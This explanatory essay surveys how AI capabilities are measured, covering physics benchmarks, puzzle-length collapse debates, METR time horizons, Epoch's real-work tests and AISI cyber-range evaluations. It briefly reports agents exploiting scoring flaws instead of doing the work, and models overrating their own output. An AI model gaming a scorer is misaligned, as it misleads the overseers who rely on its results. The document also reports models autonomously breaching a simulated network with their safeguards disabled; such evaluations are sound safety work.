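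One problem concerns the Page time of a black hole, roughly when information starts to come back out. A published paper had worked out a similar case in five dimensions, but the problem is set in four. A solver has to find the paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, and solve them numerically, taking special care near points where they break down. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this.

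Chandra and colleagues ran five agents, once with web access and once without. The costs below are averages for the runs with web access, at list prices.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
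| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Some of GPT-6 Astra's answers first looked wrong, but the contributors then found subtle mistakes in their own solutions, and the model was right. Bad answer keys seem to be a wider problem in this field. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts re-grade existing physics tests for *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* and found broken evaluations and leading benchmarks close to saturation. As recently as February 2025, Chung, Gao and colleagues judged the best models "still of limited use for researchers" in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*.

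The exact scores are somewhat uncertain because each agent attempted the full set only once in each condition. An agent that solves such problems 94% of the time would still get 49 or more out of 50 in about one run in five. Unexpectedly, GLM scored higher without the web, largely because a single sign error spread through a group of linked problems. Some contributors had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked.

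The agents solved nearly as many problems without web access as with it. Many of the problems depend on detailed formulas from the literature, and at least one uses notation that a person would have to look up in the paper that defines it. The agents must therefore have memorised large parts of the physics literature. They still had to apply those formulas to cases that no paper had worked out, so they needed both memory and reasoning, and both count as ability for a physicist who wants a correct calculation.

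The problems test little of the work that comes before a calculation. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which known techniques extend an existing result, and advised contributors to publish anything important instead of submitting it. Physicists also have to build theories, choose questions worth asking and turn them into something they can calculate. When a calculation proves too hard, a good physicist looks for an easier one that is still interesting. In the team's experience, current agents are poor at this, and they propose problems about details that people find dull. The team did not measure either weakness.

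With web access, GPT-6 Astra solved every problem but one, which gives a curve and requires an equation that would produce it. No other agent solved that problem either. The intended solution relies on a strained reading of the prompt, so the failures are weak evidence about the agents' limits.

### Changed names, numbers and irrelevant details

Writing new research problems takes a lot of work. An easier method is to change something in an existing question that should make no difference to a solver who understands it. In the 2024 paper *GSM-Symbolic*, researchers at Apple turned school word problems into templates, filled them with new names and numbers, and in some versions added an irrelevant detail. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes one of these questions, in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a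 bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. A solver who has learned that every number in a word problem matters will subtract the five small kiwis and get 185. All the models the researchers tested did substantially worse when such details were added.

Those models are now old, and their failures don't indicate what a frontier model of 2026 can do, but the method is still useful. Many of the problems in TheoPhysEval are also altered questions, at research level, and some agents failed them in the same way. On the Page time problem, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 took the formulas for five dimensions from the published paper and used them unchanged in four. Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake on another problem when it had web access, taking its starting values from a reference although the prompt gave different ones. Without web access, it got them right.

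An altered question is informative only if it is as hard as the original, and the simplest way to check is to give both versions to people. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and her colleague Martha Lewis did this with letter puzzles on which GPT-3 had matched or beaten people. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what pqrs changes to. The answer is pqrt. Mitchell and Lewis then gave solvers a new alphabet, with some letters reordered or with symbols in place of letters. If x comes straight after s in the new alphabet, the answer becomes pqrx. People did about as well as before, and the GPT models did much worse. Without the human results, the models' lower scores could have been explained by the new puzzles being harder.

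### Longer puzzles and Apple's collapse

Testers can also keep the rules of a puzzle fixed and make it longer. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The same method works at every size, so a player who understands it can in principle solve the puzzle with any number of disks.

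*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee et al., June 2025) tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles, using a simulator to check every move. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, it began to fall at seven or eight disks. Near the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Including the full solution procedure in the prompt did not help.

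In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of actors and agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is there too. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, yet it almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the model had seen few of the larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web.

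Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, blamed the test instead. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the models had been marked wrong for not solving an unsolvable puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, some models had stopped writing out moves "to avoid making this too long". When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. This result is weak evidence of reasoning, since the program is a textbook exercise that a model can recall.

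The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Apple's revised paper keeps only River Crossing puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The objection about length is weaker, because by Lawsen's own estimate of ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for about 12 disks, and the models failed well before that. Shojaee and colleagues add that on the eight-disk puzzle the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports a retest in which no answer reached the token limit, and also concludes that token limits were not the main cause.

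Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, fixed both experiments and repeated them with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that its length was no longer a problem, but the model still failed at around eight disks. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, it reliably handled 100 pairs with a four-person boat and had little trouble with two-person boats, the size used in Apple's three-pair puzzle. It struggled most with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work.

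### Does a collapse mean that the model wasn't reasoning?

Suppose a model makes each move correctly 99% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. Its chance of finishing the puzzle is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The chance falls from 73% to almost nothing over four disks, with no change in how the model works. A sudden drop can therefore come from rare mistakes in a long task.

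Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, developed this idea for repetitive tasks such as addition and list reversal. They found that independent mistakes do not fit the data well, and they proposed that small errors build up in the attention mechanism, the part of a model that picks out which earlier words matter for the next one. When the accumulated error passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Their formula for the accuracy a on a task of length c has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which the output can plausibly go wrong. For q = 2 it reduces to:

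a = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

With r = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on three models and about 200,000 prompts. It closely matched the results on most tasks but failed completely on one.

Shojaee and colleagues had tested whether random slips caused the collapse by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next token. The collapse remained, so chance in choosing tokens did not cause it. But the errors that Raju and Netrapalli describe arise inside the model, so this setting would not remove them.

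Failing a short puzzle is better evidence that a model lacks understanding than failing a long one, because errors have less time to build up. Apple's strongest evidence is therefore Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trouble with three-pair River Crossing, which takes only 11 moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded at River Crossing with two-seat boats, which suggests that the weakness was limited to particular models.

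Newer models can solve harder puzzles before they start to fail. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models from 2025 on nine puzzles at increasing levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved logic puzzles up to the sixth level, while most others failed from the third. On the Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level. No model solved the fifth level of a puzzle about measuring water with jugs. Doing well on one puzzle did not mean a model would do well on the rest.

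Utsho and colleagues argue that real reasoning should decline gradually, so they infer from the models' sharp collapse that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. This inference is weak because the calculation above, also from their paper, shows a constant rate of slips producing a sharp collapse. The uneven results across puzzles are better evidence for their conclusion, since a general method should carry over from one puzzle to the next.

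In all these tests, the models are not allowed to run programs. Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban by comparing it to a mathematics exam, where the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands. The ban is reasonable for a study of reasoning, but a tester who wants to know what a system can do should lift it, because a model that writes and runs a ten-line program can solve the disk puzzle for any number of disks.

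### Reading the working

A correct final answer can hide a faulty argument, so *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, assesses the derivations. It has 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that change the theoretical conditions. The remaining failures involve missing arguments and misunderstood theory as well as algebra mistakes. TheoPhysEval checks only final answers and would miss such gaps, although a wrong argument will seldom produce the right number when the answer cannot be guessed.

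Mitchell's group found that AI models can reach right answers for the wrong reasons. The group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other reasoning models simple grid puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, each built around one concept such as "inside and outside", and asked them to state the rule they were using. When the models produced the right grid, the stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. In the other cases, the rule was either wrong or fitted the examples by accident. The models received the grids as digits that stood for colours, which may allow shortcuts that aren't available to a person looking at the colours.

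A model may state a different rule from the one it used to compute its answer, and so may a person. Testers can avoid relying on the stated rule by giving the solver a new grid on which the intended rule and the accidental one lead to different answers.

Writing out steps helps models with long tasks. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models that answered without doing so struggled to chain more than a few steps, even on a deliberately simple task. Among the models that reasoned in writing, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in one go and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. The writing matters less on some other problems. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) found that models that skipped the long thinking phase matched or outperformed the same models with it, when the tester allowed enough attempts and counted a problem as solved if any of them succeeded. An assessor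 who reads the written steps can therefore miss part of how the model reached its answer.

Mathematics offers the best check on an argument, because a computer can verify every line of a formal proof. If the theorem was an open problem, the model can't have recalled the proof. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion and which AI agents solved with a formal proof in 2026.

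### Mitchell's case for borrowing from animal and infant research

Mitchell, of the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* that AI researchers should use the methods psychologists developed for studying babies and animals, who cannot explain their own thinking. The essay follows a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine learning conference, and Mitchell published its six principles in AI Magazine in 2026. The principles include watching for one's own tendency to see human traits in machines, testing rival explanations with control experiments, varying the questions, and examining how a system gets its answers.

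The classic warning is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was reading tiny changes in the questioner's expression that told him when to stop. An official study in 1904 found the ability genuine, since Hans could perform even when his trainer was away. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face.

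A more recent example is a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill while one puppet pushed it up and another pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others. In 2012 another group noticed that the climber bounced at the top of the hill only after it was helped. When it bounced in both scenes, the babies chose each puppet about equally often. The lead researcher of the first study disputed this in 2015, and in 2024 a repeat of the experiment across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

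Mitchell complains that AI research rarely goes through such rounds of challenge and that most studies report a single accuracy figure. The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking* supports this. Its worst error made the models look weaker than they were, and a basic control, checking that each puzzle had a solution, would have prevented it. Mitchell mostly warns that benchmarks overstate ability, but the same controls can also reveal ability that a bad test has hidden.

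Mitchell's evidence comes from models up to o3, and GPT-6 Astra's score on new physics calculations is hard to explain by shortcuts like those Clever Hans used. Controls are still worth running whether models pass or fail, just as Pfungst's experiments would have been equally useful if the horse had passed.

### The King's College London test

In April 2025, King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* announced SuperARC, a test by a team under Hector Zenil. It builds on the link between intelligence and short programs that also underlies Legg and Hutter's formula. A system that finds a short program for a sequence has discovered the pattern in it and can run the program further to predict what comes next. Versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and other models mostly failed to find such programs and tended to return ones that just print the sequence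 they had received. Some newer versions did worse than older ones, and the team concluded that the leading models were still far from AGI or superintelligence.

Finding the rule behind a sequence is a real skill, and testers can generate as many new sequences as they like, which makes memorisation difficult. But sometimes the best answer is a program that simply prints the sequence. A program that prints 3, 1, 4, 1, 5 is much shorter than one that calculates the digits of π, so a scorer who counts every such program as a failure will penalise the shortest solution. Like Legg and Hutter's score, the test must also use an approximation, and a different approximation could change how the models rank.

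The larger claim, that the test detects the foundations of superintelligence, needs evidence that systems with high scores are also highly capable at other tasks. The announcement includes no such evidence and no human scores. A specialised program might do very well on sequences and be unable to do anything else, just as Stockfish can only play chess. The models in the study also predate all five agents in the TheoPhysEval comparison, so their failures can't show what today's models lack. Zenil founded a company that applies "Superintelligence to healthcare", and the team favours systems that combine machine learning with symbolic logic. These are reasons to want an independent replication, though they don't make the results wrong. For now, SuperARC is best treated as a test of finding patterns in sequences.

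### Should reasoning unlike a human's count for less?

Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes Mitchell's view that AI is an "alien intelligence" that works through mechanisms unlike ours. Some people discount what AI systems do because of such differences, while others see this as a double standard. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports the argument that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide.

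The weaker evidence is enough for people because we know which human abilities go together. A student who can solve the Page time problem can certainly add up kiwis, so an examiner wouldn't check. A model's abilities can be so uneven that this inference fails, so an assessor has to test more of them directly. Claims about a model therefore need more evidence, but an ability shown by that evidence is worth no less in a model than in a person.

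In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus welcomed Apple's results but conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. He argued that we should expect more of a machine because people invented computers to do such tedious work without mistakes. That is a fair standard for a product, but as a test of whether something reasons, it would also rule out most of the people who fail the puzzle.

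CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* summarises an August 2026 Science article that opposes judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human. For measuring capability, that seems right about how a system reaches its answers, though human performance remains a useful standard for the answers themselves. Chess programs examine millions of positions that no grandmaster would consider, and they still win. A shortcut deserves less credit because it breaks when the question changes, and a memorised answer because it covers only one question. A strange method that keeps working on new, altered and longer problems deserves full credit. Its strangeness still matters when choosing what to test, because the method may fail where no person would.

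## Measuring how much work a system can do on its own

"Autonomy" can mean either what a system is allowed to do without a person's approval or how much it can do before it needs help. A thermostat is allowed to run a building's heating all winter, but it can do nothing else. A frontier model in a chat window waits for someone to type a message, yet the same model might repair a large program without help if it had a computer and permission to act. The people who run a system can change its permissions in a minute, so permissions reveal little about capability. To measure ability, testers have to let the system act alone, where its mistakes do no harm, and see how much it can do.

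Most of the physics problems described earlier would take an expert a day or less, so they cannot be used to test how well a system handles longer jobs. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents, has a measure designed to test this.

### From timed experts to a single number

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it has a given chance of success, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates time horizons.

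METR first pays professionals to do tasks that a program can score, mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5.

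Before testing an agent, testers adjust the software around its model on a small set of practice tasks, so that avoidable faults don't hide what the agent can do. The agent then attempts each task in the main set six times, within a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work, and correct those scores. The whole process usually takes at least a week or two.

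Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

P is the chance of success, t is the time a human expert needs, and h is the 50% horizon. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and P is one half. The number k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. At the 80% horizon, (t/h)^k has to equal 1/4, so anyone who knows both horizons can work out k:

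k = ln 4 / ln(h / 80% horizon)

For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures in 2025 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported. That gives a k of about 0.8. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, and the 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, so k is about 0.6. The formula then predicts these success rates:

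| Time a human expert needs | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 93% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 82% |
| 8 hours | 27% | 56% |
| 40 hours | 9% | 33% |

The lower k for Opus 4.6 means that its success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. It has a one-in-three chance at a task that would take an expert a working week, but it also fails nearly one in five tasks that take an hour. A user who can discard half of the results can give it 12-hour jobs, but one who needs it to succeed four times out of five has to keep to jobs of about an hour.

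The prediction for the 40-hour task is very rough. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour figure. With the same k, the bottom of that range implies a 23% chance of success on a 40-hour task, and the top implies 57%.

### What a two-hour horizon does not mean

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a human would need for the task. METR rejects the common reading that an agent can work alone for that long. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up.

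A system with a 50% success rate overall can also succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that includes its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running it again would help only on the mixed third. A user who knows which kinds of task it always gets right can rely on it for those far more than a user who knows only the 50% figure.

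METR counts work as one long task only if its parts depend on each other. An example is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour.

METR's task times come from experts who start out knowing nothing about the project. An employee who knows the code might do the same job in much less time, so the times are probably too long as estimates for an employee. Another bias could make them too short, because METR averages only the successful attempts, and the people who gave up might have needed the longest.

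A horizon measured on software also doesn't tell us the horizon for other work. In 2025 METR studied nine benchmarks in fields including mathematics, robotics and self-driving, and found that horizons grew at broadly similar rates but differed greatly in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only a few minutes in some other job. Most jobs also involve dealing with people and have no program to score the result. The agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks, and their scores were substantially lower when based on the overall quality of the work instead of whether it passed automatic checks.

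METR publishes no 99% horizon, and calculating one from the other two is unreliable. The formula would give about 26 seconds for GPT-5 and 20 seconds for Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.6 is clearly the stronger model. At that level, one broken task or careless mistake can change the result a great deal, and METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it properly.

### Seven months, or three?

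In March 2025 METR reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, repeated the estimate with 228 tasks, up from 170, including 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Growth per year, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
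| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

The figure for the whole period in version 1.1 reuses the old results for models from before 2023. The choice of starting year affects the trend more than the choice of tasks does, but the new tasks also made the trend steeper, even though the models had not changed. They cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

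Even the software that runs the tests makes some difference. When METR moved the old tasks to new testing software, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Both changes are well within the wide margins of error.

METR's curve is based on the assumption that multiplying the human time by ten always adds the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian dropped this assumption and re-analysed 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose with human time between about 2 and 30 minutes, but it rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

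GPT-4 had a time horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. Models crossed the easy stretch in between, so part of the rapid growth in those years probably comes from the measurement scale. The scale doesn't explain the growth that followed, which was all above the easy stretch. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours about a year after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a doubling roughly every hundred days.

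### Running out of hard tasks

A test can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if it contains tasks that the model usually fails. By early 2026 METR had few of those left, which is partly why the interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide. METR had also timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. In April the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that the chart "might be obsolete soon". On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

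The next evaluation did not give a time horizon. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June, METR (2026) tested it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. METR said it couldn't set an upper limit on the model's ability with these tasks, and would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone.

METR still reached a judgement, because the failures were informative. Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions in difficult tasks. On a separate, open-ended research problem, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information mattered most. METR concluded that the model could probably not "fully and reliably automate R&D for frontier projects spanning multiple weeks", and that it was roughly in line with the existing trend. METR based the second conclusion partly on information from Anthropic,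 the model's developer. It added that a more confident assessment would take more time, tests and information.

METR also tested the successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says the findings are consistent with its view that the model's effect on the company's AI research is in line with current trends. This is a developer's one-sentence summary of an outside test, so it deserves less weight than METR's own account of Mythos 5.

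### The November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The paper covers public models and concentrates on skills that matter for AI research, since a system that could do such research alone might speed up the development of its successors.

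The update keeps the basic method of measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as open-ended tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Exponential growth continued on the tasks that a program can check. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles about every 3.6 months, which means it grows tenfold in a year. The result fits the earlier data reasonably well, since a horizon of 12 hours in February would have reached 40 hours by about August at the same pace.

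The models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. In one task, they had to design new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. Newsroom America reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. In another task, the models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The difference probably has a lot to do with training. Developers improve models with reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards successful attempts and the model becomes more likely to repeat what worked. This works well for code and proofs, which a computer can check, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice.

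The update leaves much uncertain. The human times for the longest tasks are estimates by METR's experts for jobs that nobody has timed, so the figure of "a working week" is only as accurate as those estimates. If they are a third too high, a 40-hour horizon is really 30 hours. The judgement tasks rely on the opinions of a few researchers. To interpret a score of zero, an assessor would need to know how often evaluations designed by people satisfy the same judges, since most proposals by junior researchers might fail too. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has often criticised AI benchmarks, welcomed the move toward creative tasks and wasn't surprised that models fall short on them, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

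It is also unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks. If it carries over with a delay, judgement scores will rise after the time horizon does. If judgement needs a kind of training that developers don't yet have, the time horizon could reach a month or a year while models still choose the wrong things to work on.

### Does the chart describe real work?

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons of this kind with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. An eight-hour horizon extrapolated from the chart would therefore correspond to about 15 minutes at OpenAI. The scenario *AI 2027* overshoots both companies' figures by a factor of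 more than 100.

The longer horizons in this comparison are not METR's measurements. Forecasters inferred them from the models' scores on a combined index of benchmarks, so some of the gap may come from errors in that inference. METR can also reply that it has always warned against reading the chart this way. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it expects much shorter horizons where work is messy. Naam's figures provide an estimate of how much shorter, and the difference is startling. They are strong evidence against the view that a week-long horizon means a company can hand over a week of an employee's work.

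Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict, which is harder to answer. METR's work on other fields suggested that horizons differ in level but grow at similar rates. If that held for office work, the internal horizon would reach the same levels a year or two later. With slower growth, it would fall further and further behind. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, and a few more quarters of it would help more than further argument about the chart.

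### Epoch's attempt to replace its own staff

One way to avoid the problem of clean tasks is to test AI systems on an organisation's real work. Early in 2026, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave AI systems some of his own tasks, and they failed all of them. In October, Epoch widened the test to regular tasks from across the organisation, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports the results.

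They give three reasons why benchmark scores rise faster than the economic effects of AI: benchmarks often compare new models with old ones rather than with people, they tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. In Epoch's test, a model has to gather the background itself, use the same sorts of tools as the staff, and meet the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

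In October, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% on Epoch's grading scheme. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor, while Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two new models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmarks. None of the six met the employee standard on any task.

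The averages can mislead because they count partial success. A report with accurate data and clear charts that misses the main finding might earn two thirds of the points and still be useless to whoever asked for it. METR's method would count it as a failure. Epoch's scheme shows how close the work came to succeeding, and the comparison with the employee standard shows whether anyone could use it without changes.

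The weaknesses resemble those that METR saw in Mythos 5. On research tasks, the models recycled existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people. This is a serious handicap for an agent that works alone, because it has to decide for itself when a job is finished. Results were better on a narrower task, analysing a data centre, where two of the Claude models did as well as a contractor would.

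These results come from one small research organisation, Epoch, whose own staff did the grading. They may have been strict because they were grading a possible replacement for themselves, and tasks from a law firm or a hospital could give different results. But an employer deciding whether to hand a job to an AI system has to make the same kind of judgement, so the test is closer to that decision than a time horizon measured in hours. It also separates two models that had scored level on benchmarks.

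### Breaking into a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, and tests whether a model can carry out a complete attack on one without human help. Such an attack is a long task whose success is easy to verify.

AISI divides one of its earlier ranges, The Last Ones, into 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Counting steps distinguishes a model that gets halfway from one that fails at the start, even when neither can finish. AISI noted that its ranges lacked important features of a well-defended network. They had no active defenders and little defensive software, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts.

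The designers of those ranges had also planted weaknesses for the models to find. For its next range, Zero Energy, AISI set out to build a network with no deliberate way in. The work took five months and involved the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports on three OpenAI models. The figures here come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

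| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had not previously seen models on its ranges form hypotheses, run experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools.

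Twelve successes in twelve runs are strong evidence of reliability on this network. A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all twelve. The 11 successes of GPT-6 Astra are slightly weaker evidence, because they leave out runs that did not finish. Both results are weaker evidence about other networks, since all the runs attacked the same one and a model that breaks into it every time may fail to break into another.

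The conditions favoured the models in other ways. AISI had switched off their safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could get from them. A configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than AISI had planned. As on the earlier ranges, no human defenders were watching, and the median attack took 15 hours, which would give a security team time to notice it. AISI still thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to place both models at "Critical", a threshold for dangerous cyber capability in the company's safety rules.

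The same family of models can thus break into a hardened network every time but fail to write a research plan that Epoch would accept from an employee. An attacker knows at once whether a step has worked, but a researcher may need months to discover that a plan was bad, and an agent that misjudges its own work will not discover this any sooner.

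## Comparing systems at and above the human level

Epoch's office tasks and AISI's simulated networks give results in different units, so nobody can say whether 82% on the office tasks is better than twelve break-ins out of twelve on the networks. Models from different years are just as hard to compare, because a benchmark that separated the models of 2023 is too easy for those of 2026, and the older models score close to zero on the new benchmarks. The two generations may therefore have no informative test in common.

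### Putting different tests on one scale

Examiners have long had this problem with students who sit different papers. Their usual solution, item response theory, estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the papers at the same time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) applies the idea to AI models, and Epoch uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

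P = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

P is the score that a model should get on a benchmark, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. If C equals D, the model should score 50%. The slope α sets how quickly the score changes as a model moves away from that point. Epoch illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, and different slopes:

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
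|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

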